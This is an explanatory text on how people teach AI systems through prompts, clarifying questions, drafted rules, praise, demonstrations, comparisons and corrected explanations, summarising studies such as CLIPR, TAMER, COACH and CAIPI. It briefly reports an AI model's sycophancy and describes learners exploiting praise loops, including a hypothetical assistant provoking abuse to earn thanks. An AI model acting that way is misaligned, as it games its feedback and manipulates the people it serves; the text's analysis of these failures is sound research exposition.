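When an instruction doesn't cover a case, the model still has to do something, and its developer decides what it should aim for. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should combine "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around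 Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec also has a new heading on context, which covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Whether an instruction lasts from one session to the next is a separate problem.

The Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. A filter told to remove personal attacks would make the first mistake if it deleted a comment that quoted an insult in order to defend the victim. It would make the second if it let insults through because it predicted that the user would eventually be glad to have read them. The model may raise this possibility with the user, but it should not treat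 its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the Spec recommends that the model cover the different possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. This is easier in a conversation than in a comment filter. Wang and colleagues' software required a decision on every comment, so the model could not ask what the teacher meant by "attack".

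Mowshowitz objects that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. A teacher who shows a filter only vicious threats and friendly greetings also gives it little guidance on such cases. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Reuters report. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published specifications, notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o also made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec of the time. A teacher can use the Spec to predict how a model will fill the gaps in a prompt, but has to check the results.

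### Models that ask

A model that asks about the gaps could spare the teacher some of this checking. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite precise descriptions of software problems to make them vague. A second model then had to work from the vague versions to find the parts of the program that needed changing. It could question a simulated user, another language model that could see the original description. The second model's F1 score was 44 out of 100 when the researchers trained it without letting it ask questions, and 64.5 when they let it ask and trained it to ask well.

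The training had to teach the model which questions to ask, because answering questions about everything is almost as much work as doing the job oneself. The model received a bonus of 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the original description. It lost 0.1 for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do research. With these incentives, 76% of sessions demanded little of the user, compared with 38% without them. The model found the right parts of the program almost as often without the incentives.

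These users were simulated, and they had the unusual advantage that a complete description of what they wanted already existed. Sun and colleagues also studied real people, who were significantly more satisfied with the trained model's help on coding tasks. But programmers with a bug to fix may have a clearer goal than someone who is vaguely annoyed by the comments they receive.

*ACCORD* (2026) tests AI models on 200 shopping and travel tasks in which simulated users have several kinds of unstated preference, including some they have not formed yet. Some users have not mentioned a fact such as their shoe size. Others have to choose another colour because the one they want is out of stock, or want a feature only after they learn that it exists. The five models tested coped with the first kind but struggled with the others. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences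 less than 30% of the time. Instructing the models to consider at each step whether they were uncertain about the user's wishes did not help. Newer models may do better.

People can't state a preference they haven't formed. Someone may not know that they object to jokes about a shooting until one appears under their video. Asking them in advance to list what they find offensive won't reveal that objection, but showing them a few borderline comments might. This is one reason to combine prompts with labels, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a future system could use a handful of labelled comments to propose the wording of a prompt.

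### Models that draft the rules

If the model writes the instruction, the teacher only has to judge whether it is right. ConstitutionMaker, an early tool of this kind, let people critique a chatbot's replies and turned their critiques into written principles for it to follow. TidyBot, a household robot, used a language model to derive general rules from examples of where a person wanted things put.

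*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that drafts its rules from a conversation with the user. It starts with about ten typical requests, such as "Bring me a drink", and the possible responses to them, but isn't told which responses are right. A language model looks for differences between the responses that might matter to the user, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about those the conversation hasn't settled. It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". For a comment filter, the rules might be to remove insults aimed at other commenters and keep those aimed at politicians, and the teacher could read them and object.

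The rules can change later. CLIPR handles requests in batches and records the share *a* of each batch that it gets right. Once it has a history, it considers asking another question if

μ − *a* > ασ,

where μ is the average accuracy so far, σ is the standard deviation and α is a sensitivity setting, 1.5 in the main experiments. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points, accuracy would have to fall below 74%. If the user's answer leads to a revised set of rules, CLIPR tries it out on the decisions that it has already made since the last revision, and adopts it only if it does at least as well on them as the old set.

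On three sets of household tasks with simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred response 83%, 48% and 67% of the time. TidyBot's method, which drafts rules from labelled examples, scored 75%, 36% and 31%, and a model with no information about the user scored 50%, 28% and 31%. TidyBot's method did no better than the model with no information on the third set, where each user had a fixed order of preference within ten categories, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. It had only eleven examples to learn from, and a single choice of Coke doesn't show which drink the person would like second, though a direct question can establish this.

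Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30. On kitchen tasks like those used for the questions, CLIPR was right 84% of the time. That was significantly more often than GATE (70%), which asks questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules, and CIPHER (61%), which learns from corrections. On unfamiliar tasks, CLIPR scored 87% and GATE 85%, not a significant difference, so writing the rules down helped mainly with familiar tasks. Written rules are also easier to inspect, and the researchers found that rules drafted by one language model often worked with another.

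Results were worse with real people than with simulated users. On the same familiar tasks, CLIPR had scored 95% and GATE 100% with simulated users. GATE's drop to 70% with real people may be partly because it could ask them only five questions, compared with fifteen in the simulation. The simulated users were also easier to learn from than people answering on the spot, because they had a fixed profile and were told never to invent a preference.

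Reading the rules did not give people an accurate idea of how well the rules worked. Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences, but the system still chose wrongly in about one in six of the familiar tasks. People can easily agree with a rule such as "prefer healthier options" and still disagree with how a model applies it to a particular snack.

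CLIPR's check on its own revisions offers some protection. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the system adopted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions. However, the check assumes that the user judges every decision and that their preferences stay the same. The owner of a comment filter, for example, mostly notices unwanted comments left in the feed. If the filter received feedback only on the mistakes its owner noticed, a revision that removed far too many comments could pass the check with a perfect score.

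## Teaching with praise, demonstrations and comparisons

Feedback can mislead a machine even when the teacher reacts to everything it does. The teacher might use praise to get the machine to repeat an action, to tell it that it is improving, or to direct its attention to something. The learning algorithm has one of these meanings built in, and the teacher usually doesn't know which.

### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

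Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could teach Sophie only by sending rewards between −1 and 1, which they did by dragging the mouse up or down. They could click on an object first to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described all of these rewards as feedback. The algorithm ignored the clicks and applied every reward to the state of the whole kitchen.

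Many participants used the clicks to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. The algorithm could not represent a hint about the next action, so it treated these rewards as praise for what had already happened.

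Participants also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its progress does not explain the preference. Several said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Participants may also have concluded that criticism had no effect, because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

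All but one of the participants eventually succeeded, partly because they adapted. Many stopped clicking on objects after noticing that the clicks made no difference, and people rewarded Sophie more often once they saw that rewards helped. But the participants were not all novices, rating their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. People with less experience might have taken longer to work out what the robot was doing with their feedback.

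Amershi and colleagues report that the robot learned significantly better after the researchers changed the software to accept hints. They also describe an experiment in which people could teach a simulated drone through demonstrations, feedback or examples of a concept. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally gave it after teaching in one of the other ways.

### What the algorithm does with praise

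Sophie's algorithm treated praise as something to collect. For each action *a* in each state *s*, it estimated the total reward to come:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *f*₀ + γ*f*₁ + γ²*f*₂ + …

Here *f*₀ is the reward for the action, *f*₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and Sophie's was 0.75. The robot then chose the action with the highest total.

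*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, a method for learning from praise. TAMER builds a model of how the teacher would react to each possible action and chooses the action with the best predicted reaction. After each real reaction, it corrects the model by a fraction of the error. It does not update the model when the teacher is silent, because the teacher may have stopped watching. It also ignores future rewards, on the assumption that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's consequences when judging it.

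Nine people used TAMER to train a program to play Tetris, and at least a quarter of them could not program. By the third game, their programs cleared about 66 lines on average. A standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Human judgement gave the programs a good start, but other methods eventually played far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

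TAMER assumes that a given action always deserves the same reaction. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by having people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The dog followed a script. On its first two attempts, it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 to 50. Those whose dog had been walking through the green squares gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour twice and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

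So people judge an action partly by comparing it with what they have come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH around this. It interprets feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the learner's current behaviour would earn from that state. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does, and shrinks to zero as the action becomes usual. A mediocre action can therefore deserve praise from a teacher early on and criticism later. After each action, COACH changes the settings θ that control its behaviour by

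Δθ = α · *f* · ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*),

where *f* is the feedback, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the learner would choose that action, ∇π is the direction in which to change the settings to make it more likely, and α is the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

The difference matters when a teacher gives less praise over time. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving it many rewards in quick succession. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier bursts that it lowered TAMER's predicted reaction to staying still below its predicted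 reaction to moving. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour. A comment filter's owner who praised it often in the first week and only occasionally in the second could cause the same unlearning.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. However, the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used the strategies that the method supports, so the result is weak evidence of how novices would do. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was built for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

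### Going back and forth for praise

Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a path to a house, and its owner gives it +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. The lesson ends when the dog goes in. A dog that walks straight there earns 4 points. If it first steps back and then forward ten times, it earns 9, because each round trip adds half a point. A learner that adds up rewards and values future ones as much as present ones will therefore never go in, even though the owner praised every correct step and punished every wrong one.

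Discounting can prevent this. One step from the house, going in earns 1. Stepping back, returning and then going in earns −0.5 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. That is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.82, so the dog turns back with a discount factor of 0.9 but goes in with Sophie's 0.75.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits" and trace them to people's habit of giving more praise than criticism. They note that researchers who trained machines with human reward had mostly used discount factors of 0.9 or less, and TAMER's is effectively 0, whereas values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward. Loops are a good reason to give future reward so little weight, but Amershi and colleagues report that learners trained to value long-term human reward coped better with changes in their surroundings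 and with unfamiliar situations. Knox and Stone got this to work by letting the task continue after the learner reached the goal, so that success no longer ended the praise.

COACH in its simplest form avoids the loop because it does not credit a step back with the praise that follows. Suppose the dog steps forward with probability *p* and otherwise steps back, where *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and θ is the only setting that training adjusts. By the update rule, a praised step forward raises θ by α(1 − *p*), and a punished step back raises it by 0.5α*p*. Both make the dog more likely to step forward next time. If the owner's feedback followed the advantage, praise for stepping forward would also fade as the dog learned, while stepping back would still be punished, so a round trip would no longer bring more praise than punishment. TAMER avoids the loop too, since on every tile it predicts a better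 reaction to stepping forward than to stepping back.

The protection is weaker in the version of COACH built for real-time use. People take a moment to react, so this version also applies their feedback to recent actions, multiplying it by a factor λ for each step into the past. A backward move then receives −0.5 from its own punishment and +λ from the praise for the next move, so its total is positive if λ is more than 0.5. This did little harm on the wheeled robot, which chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, because ordinary feedback lost about four-fifths of its weight within a second. A learner that made one decision every few seconds would need a much smaller λ.

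A filter that only sorts comments can't collect extra praise by repeating a cycle of actions. But an assistant that also replied to commenters, and that added up its owner's thanks for every abusive comment it removed, could earn more thanks by provoking abuse.

### Praise as a message

The dog's owner could easily break the loop by punishing each step back as much as they reward each step forward, or by saving the praise for when the dog goes in. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people do this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In their first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each on a small grid with a path, a garden and a house, and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The responses of 36 people contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers counted the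 loops using participants' own answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing, so the participants had not simply overestimated how much dogs mind a scolding.

Two patterns were common. Fifteen people tended to reward correct steps and punish incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

In a later experiment, 180 people taught dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Some of the dogs added up rewards. Others treated each reaction as evidence of which behaviour the teacher most probably wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind went into the house consistently. People did not reduce their praise for dogs that were exploiting it. Yet simulated teachers with a suitable reward scheme could teach the task to every type of dog.

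People may teach this way because it works on other people. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people interpret a punishment as a message, not just as something unpleasant to avoid, and expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

Ho and colleagues' results don't fully fit COACH's interpretation either. When a dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, people praised its correct steps less than before, but still gave them about 0.4 on a scale that ran up to 1. If praise measured only advantage, it would have fallen to zero, because an action the dog always takes has zero advantage. People's praise seems to reflect both whether an action is right and whether it is an improvement.

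In another of the experiments, the researchers had scripted the dog's progress over eight days, and the feedback had no effect. None of the 37 participants rated the dog as completely unresponsive, and all rated their own training above the midpoint of the scale. They estimated the dog's ability very accurately but were wrong about why it performed as it did, so they had no good grounds for expecting more praise to correct its next mistake.

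### Demonstrations from literal and deliberate teachers

A teacher can avoid the ambiguity of praise by showing the machine what to do, but demonstrations can be ambiguous in a different way. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that is allowed on the pavement and has to learn, by watching a person, whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal teacher, who is only trying to get somewhere, walks on it about half the time. A "pedagogic" teacher always walks on it, to show the robot that it is allowed.

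Suppose the robot starts out giving even odds that the grass is allowed, and then sees the person keep to the pavement. If it assumes a literal teacher, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes a deliberate teacher, the probability falls to zero. But if the person was just walking to work, a robot that assumed a deliberate teacher has become certain of something the person never meant to convey. Mistaking a deliberate teacher for a literal one is less serious, because the robot still draws the right conclusion here but is less sure of it than it could be.

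Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. A literal teacher paired with a robot that expects a deliberate one never does better than a deliberate teacher paired with a robot that expects a literal one. The proof starts with a literal teacher and a robot that expects one. This robot responds to the teacher as well as possible, so replacing it with any other robot cannot improve the result. A deliberate teacher is by definition at least as good as a literal one at teaching this same robot.

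They then used demonstrations in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a points penalty, and the robot had to infer which. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The robot that assumed its teachers were literal was more accurate with both groups, though the difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach.

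One reason is that about 30% of those people behaved more like literal teachers. In simulations, this mixture lowered accuracy to 90% for the robot that expected deliberate teaching, which was too small a drop to explain the whole result. Giving that robot a more realistic model of people did not help, because a model can get better at predicting what people will demonstrate while getting worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan suggest it might be better to build simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

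When someone deletes comments from their own feed, a filter could treat this as a demonstration. But they might leave a comment up because they approve of it or because they never scrolled that far. A filter designed on the assumption that people teach it deliberately would count every insult left up as approved.

### Choosing between two options

Asking which of two options is better spares the teacher from having to put a number on either or demonstrate anything. Chatbots collect this kind of feedback when they show two answers and ask the user to pick one. To learn from the choices, the system needs a model of how people choose. Milli and Dragan's literal teacher picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward *r*. With only two options, that gives

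P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

The learner looks for the rewards that make the teacher's choices most probable, then tries to produce options with high rewards. If A and B have equal rewards, the teacher picks A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, the teacher picks A 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that each option has a single value to the teacher, whatever it is compared with. If someone prefers comment A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. But a person might compare A with B by how rude they are and B with C by how relevant they are, and then prefer C to A. The formula also assumes that these values stay fixed throughout the teaching, but a teacher's idea of an unwanted comment can drift while they are labelling.

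Learning from comparisons usually assumes that the teacher's mistakes are random, and rarer when one option is much better than the other. But a teacher who tends to miss sarcasm will keep making the same mistake, and more comparisons will only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Pooling several people's choices creates a similar problem. If half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, a single set of rewards will rate A and B about equally, as if nobody had a strong preference.

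The formula also assumes that teachers compare answers on overall quality. Someone who has spent ten minutes trying to stop a chatbot from apologising might pick the worse of two answers because it contains no apology. The learner would then treat that answer as better overall.

Even a teacher who fits all these assumptions cannot convey everything through comparisons. The predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes none of them. Comparisons can therefore rank comments from most to least welcome, but they can't show where the filter should start removing them. The teacher would also have to label a few comments "keep" or "remove", or the system could sometimes offer a choice between a comment and an empty space.

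## Correcting the reasons a model gives

A filter might remove a threat against someone in Texas because the comment contains the word "Texas". Labelling the comment "remove" won't correct this, because the filter already removes it. Praise and comparisons don't help either, since they also respond to the filter's decision and not the reason for it. The teacher has to see the reason and be able to reject it.

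*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a more serious mistake of this kind. A model meant to help hospitals prioritize pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had received better care. More records from the same hospitals would have repeated the pattern, but a doctor who saw that the model counted asthma as a good sign would have known something was wrong.

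The effect of the doctor's objection depends on how the system uses it to change the model. The system can alter a number the model uses, add new training examples, or penalise the model during training for using the feature.

### Changing how much a word counts

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). In their example, an engineer named Alice wants messages from her colleague Bob to go in her "sports" folder if they mention hockey and in her "project" folder if they are about work. If she files one of his hockey messages under "sports", an ordinary classifier might learn that all messages from Bob belong there. With EluciDebug, she can tell it that "hockey" is the reason.

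The classifier treats a message as a collection of words. For each folder *c*, it calculates

Pr(*c* | message) ∝ Pr(*c*) × Pr(*w*₁ | *c*) × Pr(*w*₂ | *c*) × …

and picks the folder with the highest result. Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of the labelled messages, and the other terms are the probabilities of each word in the message, given that folder. The classifier estimates them with

Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (*P* + *T*).

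Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and *T* is the sum of *F* over all the words the classifier uses. The number *p* is normally 1, and *P* is the sum of *p* over the same words. Without *p*, a single word that had never occurred in a folder would make the whole product zero. Setting *p* to 1 is like adding one imagined occurrence of every word. EluciDebug lets the teacher choose the number of imagined occurrences for each word by dragging a bar up or down.

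Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, which together occur 100 times in each folder's labelled messages, and "goalie" occurs twice in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 2)/(10 + 100), or 3/110, for hockey and 1/110 for baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 3. If the teacher raises the word's hockey setting from 1 to 10, its hockey probability becomes (10 + 2)/(19 + 100), or 12/119, and each occurrence multiplies the odds by about 11. To get the same effect from labels, the teacher would have to find hockey messages with nine more occurrences of "goalie".

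The new setting also affects the other words, because the probabilities for a folder must add up to 1. Each of the other nine words becomes about 8% less probable in hockey messages. If a message contains ten of these words and no "goalie", its odds of being about hockey fall by more than half. Few teachers would expect this, so it helps that EluciDebug shows the effects of every change. Green and red arrows mark the numbers that rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched topic. The teacher can undo any number of changes.

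Later labels could also outweigh the teacher's setting. With ten times as many labelled messages and the same mix of words, raising the setting from 1 to 10 would make "goalie" only 1.4 times as strong, instead of 3.7 times. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the setting in proportion to the word count. Here the setting would rise to 100, and (100 + 20)/(190 + 1,000) again equals 12/119. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle always to honour the user's feedback, citing research on learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback that seemed to have no effect.

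Their principles also require explanations to be true and complete without overwhelming the user, which is difficult if a classifier uses thousands of words. Showing only the most important words would have made the explanation incomplete, so they limited the classifier itself to ten words at the start. They had found that lists of up to 50 words did not improve its F1 score. The explanation shows the same quantities that the classifier multiplies together, so it is faithful to what determined the output and not just plausible. When a teacher changes the explanation, the classifier therefore changes too.

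### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to teach a classifier to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each topic, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Thirty-seven participants could only label messages, while the other 40 could also see the classifier's explanations and change the words it used.

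The people who could correct the explanations added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, including most of the ten that the software had chosen. They also adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times and labelled 47 messages. The people who could only label did so for 182 messages, but their classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the others. Each action by someone who could correct explanations improved the score about twice as much as an action by someone who could only label.

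However, this comparison restricted the label-only classifiers to ten words at a time, and text classifiers often use every word. The researchers later rebuilt all the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages. The label-only group's classifiers then scored 0.94 and the other group's scored 0.87. The label-only group had supplied almost four times as many labels, though, and it was never ahead when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions.

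The rebuilt classifiers learned only from labels, so the word corrections did not directly contribute to their score of 0.87. That score is slightly higher than the 0.85 the same people achieved with their corrections. When messages are plentiful and each takes only a few seconds to label, half an hour may be better spent on labelling. Corrections are more useful when examples are scarce, for instance when a new insult has appeared only twice in someone's feed. The word tools also seem to have distracted people from labelling. Three people with the tools labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

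Participants then answered questions about how a similar classifier would sort twelve short messages, and why. Those who had worked with explanations averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the others' 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, which the classifier had picked up by chance. Neither group understood well that folder size also affected the decision, although every explanation had included it.

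People who had worked with explanations had an advantage on the test, because they could consult a chart of the classifier's important words while answering. Some of the 52% therefore reflects reading the chart rather than what they had learned by teaching. People who understood the classifier better also tended to build better ones, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

### Turning an objection into new examples

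EluciDebug can display everything its classifier does because the classifier is simple. A neural network has no single number for "Texas" that a teacher could lower. CAIPI, the method Teso and Kersting present in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), avoids this problem by changing only the training examples, so it works with any classifier.

CAIPI shows the teacher a case, the classifier's answer and an explanation of the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher supplies the right one. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the teacher marks the parts of the case that should not have counted. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the case, changing that part and keeping the label. For example, if the teacher marked "Texas" in "I know which street in Texas you live on", CAIPI could make copies that name Ohio, Kent and Ontario instead, all labelled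 "remove". CAIPI then retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

The copies work because they break the link between the irrelevant part and the label. Teso and Kersting show this for a support vector machine that gives each case the score

*w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *b*,

where only the feature φ₁ is relevant. During training, every unwanted comment has to score at least 1. If two copies differ only in φ₂ and both score exactly 1, subtracting one score from the other leaves *w*₂ multiplied by the difference in φ₂, which must equal zero. So *w*₂ is zero, and the classifier ignores the irrelevant feature. Copies that score well above 1 don't impose this condition, so the method discourages the classifier from using φ₂ but doesn't forbid it.

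The choice of replacement also matters. CAIPI can change the marked part at random, use an alternative value, or borrow one from another example of the same class. Borrowing would not help if every unwanted comment mentioned Texas. The copies also teach the model only that threats are unwanted wherever the victim lives, not that a friendly comment about Texas should stay. Adding the misleading feature to examples of other classes, a method mentioned in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), would teach that too.

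Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on pictures of clothing to which they had added a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch corresponded to the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network scored 98% on the training pictures and only 48% on the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a random patch raised the test score to 82%, and adding five copies of each raised it to 86%.

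These corrections covered every training picture and came from a simulated teacher who never made a mistake. A real teacher might mark a word such as "not" as irrelevant, and CAIPI would then produce examples with the wrong label. Teso and Kersting suggest giving these examples less weight if the corrections may be unreliable. Explanations can also mislead the teacher. In a longer version of the work, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Teso and Kersting warn that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and draw attention to irrelevant details, and they suggest showing explanations only after a few rounds.

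A perfect correction can still fail if it doesn't suit the learner. Teso and Kersting used small coloured pictures that each fitted both of two rules or neither, so labels alone could not show which rule was right. One rule concerned the four corners and the other the three pixels in the middle of the top row. Corrections from a simulated teacher could steer one type of support vector machine towards either rule, because that type favours solutions that use few features. They had little effect on another type, which spreads its weights over many features and continued to use both rules. Someone correcting the second type could not have known that a different learner would have responded.

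### Penalising the wrong features

Ross and colleagues put the teacher's objection into the quantity that a neural network tries to minimise during training, its loss:

*L* = *answers* + λ₁ · *reasons* + λ₂ · *size*

*answers* = −Σ *y*(*n*, *k*) log *ŷ*(*n*, *k*)

*reasons* = Σ [*A*(*n*, *d*) · ∂/∂*x*(*n*, *d*) Σ log *ŷ*(*n*, *k*)]²

*size* = Σ θ(*i*)²

The first term penalises wrong answers. For each case *n*, *y* is 1 for the correct class *k* and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability that the network gives to each class. A probability of 90% for the correct class adds 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 10% adds 2.3. The last term is standard and keeps the network's internal settings θ small.

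The middle term contains the teacher's correction. *A* is 1 if the teacher has marked feature *d* as irrelevant in case *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a slight change in that feature would alter the sum of the logarithms of the network's class probabilities. If the answer doesn't respond to the feature, the derivative is zero and there is no penalty. Ross and colleagues use logarithms of the probabilities because this worked best in practice.

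Suppose a filter's inputs are whether a comment contains a threat and whether it mentions Texas, and every labelled comment has either both features or neither. One possible filter gives each feature a weight of 2, and another gives the threat a weight of 4 and ignores Texas. If both start from −2, the log-odds of removal are 2 for a threat about Texas and −2 for a harmless comment about something else. These are probabilities of 88% and 12%, so both filters fit the labels equally well. The *size* term is smaller for the filter that uses Texas, since 2² + 2² is less than 4². But if the teacher marks "Texas" as irrelevant, each marked comment adds about 2.3 to that filter's *reasons* term and nothing to the other's. With a large enough λ₁, training will produce the filter that ignores Texas. That filter gives a threat about Ohio an 88% probability of removal, while the other gives it only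 50%.

The teacher marks features case by case, so the penalty can handle words that matter in some comments but not in others. The teacher could mark "stupid" as irrelevant in "I felt stupid" and leave it unmarked in an insult, which a simple list of words would not allow. Because the teacher's marks may be imprecise, the penalty discourages the model from using a marked feature but does not remove the feature from the data.

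λ₁ is hard to choose because the usual method is to try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. If those examples share the misleading pattern, this method favors values that let the filter use it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the *answers* and *reasons* terms are about equal, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats this advice. In Ross and colleagues' tests, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value made the network's answers no better than random guesses.

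On handwritten digits with misleading grey patches in the corners, a network without corrections scored 99.6% in training but 55% on test images where the patches had random shades. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant in every training image, the test score rose to 96%, matching the same kind of network on ordinary digits. Marking every image may not be necessary. On the small coloured pictures, which Teso and Kersting later borrowed, Ross and colleagues switched the network to the other rule by marking about 1,000 pictures (5%). Fifty were enough when every small training batch included some of them.

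Ross and colleagues also have a method for teachers who don't know which features are misleading. It trains one network, finds the features its answers depend on most, trains a second network with a penalty for relying on those features, and repeats the process. The teacher can then compare several networks that work in different ways and choose the one with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with patches, the second network matched the ordinary score, but some later ones used the patches again. The method might suit someone who can recognise a bad reason but would not have thought of it in advance.

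### Diseased leaves on jelly

Schramowski and colleagues used this penalty to correct a network that detected disease in sugar beet leaves. Their 2,410 images showed small discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected leaves, lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. The network identified infected leaves with 99% accuracy from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. This figure averages the accuracy for healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would score 50%.

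The researchers found the result suspicious because the task is difficult and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. They used a method called Grad-CAM to map the areas that mattered most to the network. For infected leaves, the network relied on the agar, which reflected light differently under them, even when the leaves had obvious spots. The researchers had kept all the images of each leaf together in either the training set or the test set, but the held-out test still did not reveal the problem because every test leaf also lay on agar.

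A plant physiologist examined the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image, marking everything except the leaf as irrelevant, and retrained the network with the penalty. The maps then showed the network using only the leaves, and often the disease spots.

To test whether the model's behaviour had also changed, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with either the average of the background areas or the average of the whole training images.

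| Test images | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background average | 81% | 87% |
| Whole-image average | 50% | 82% |

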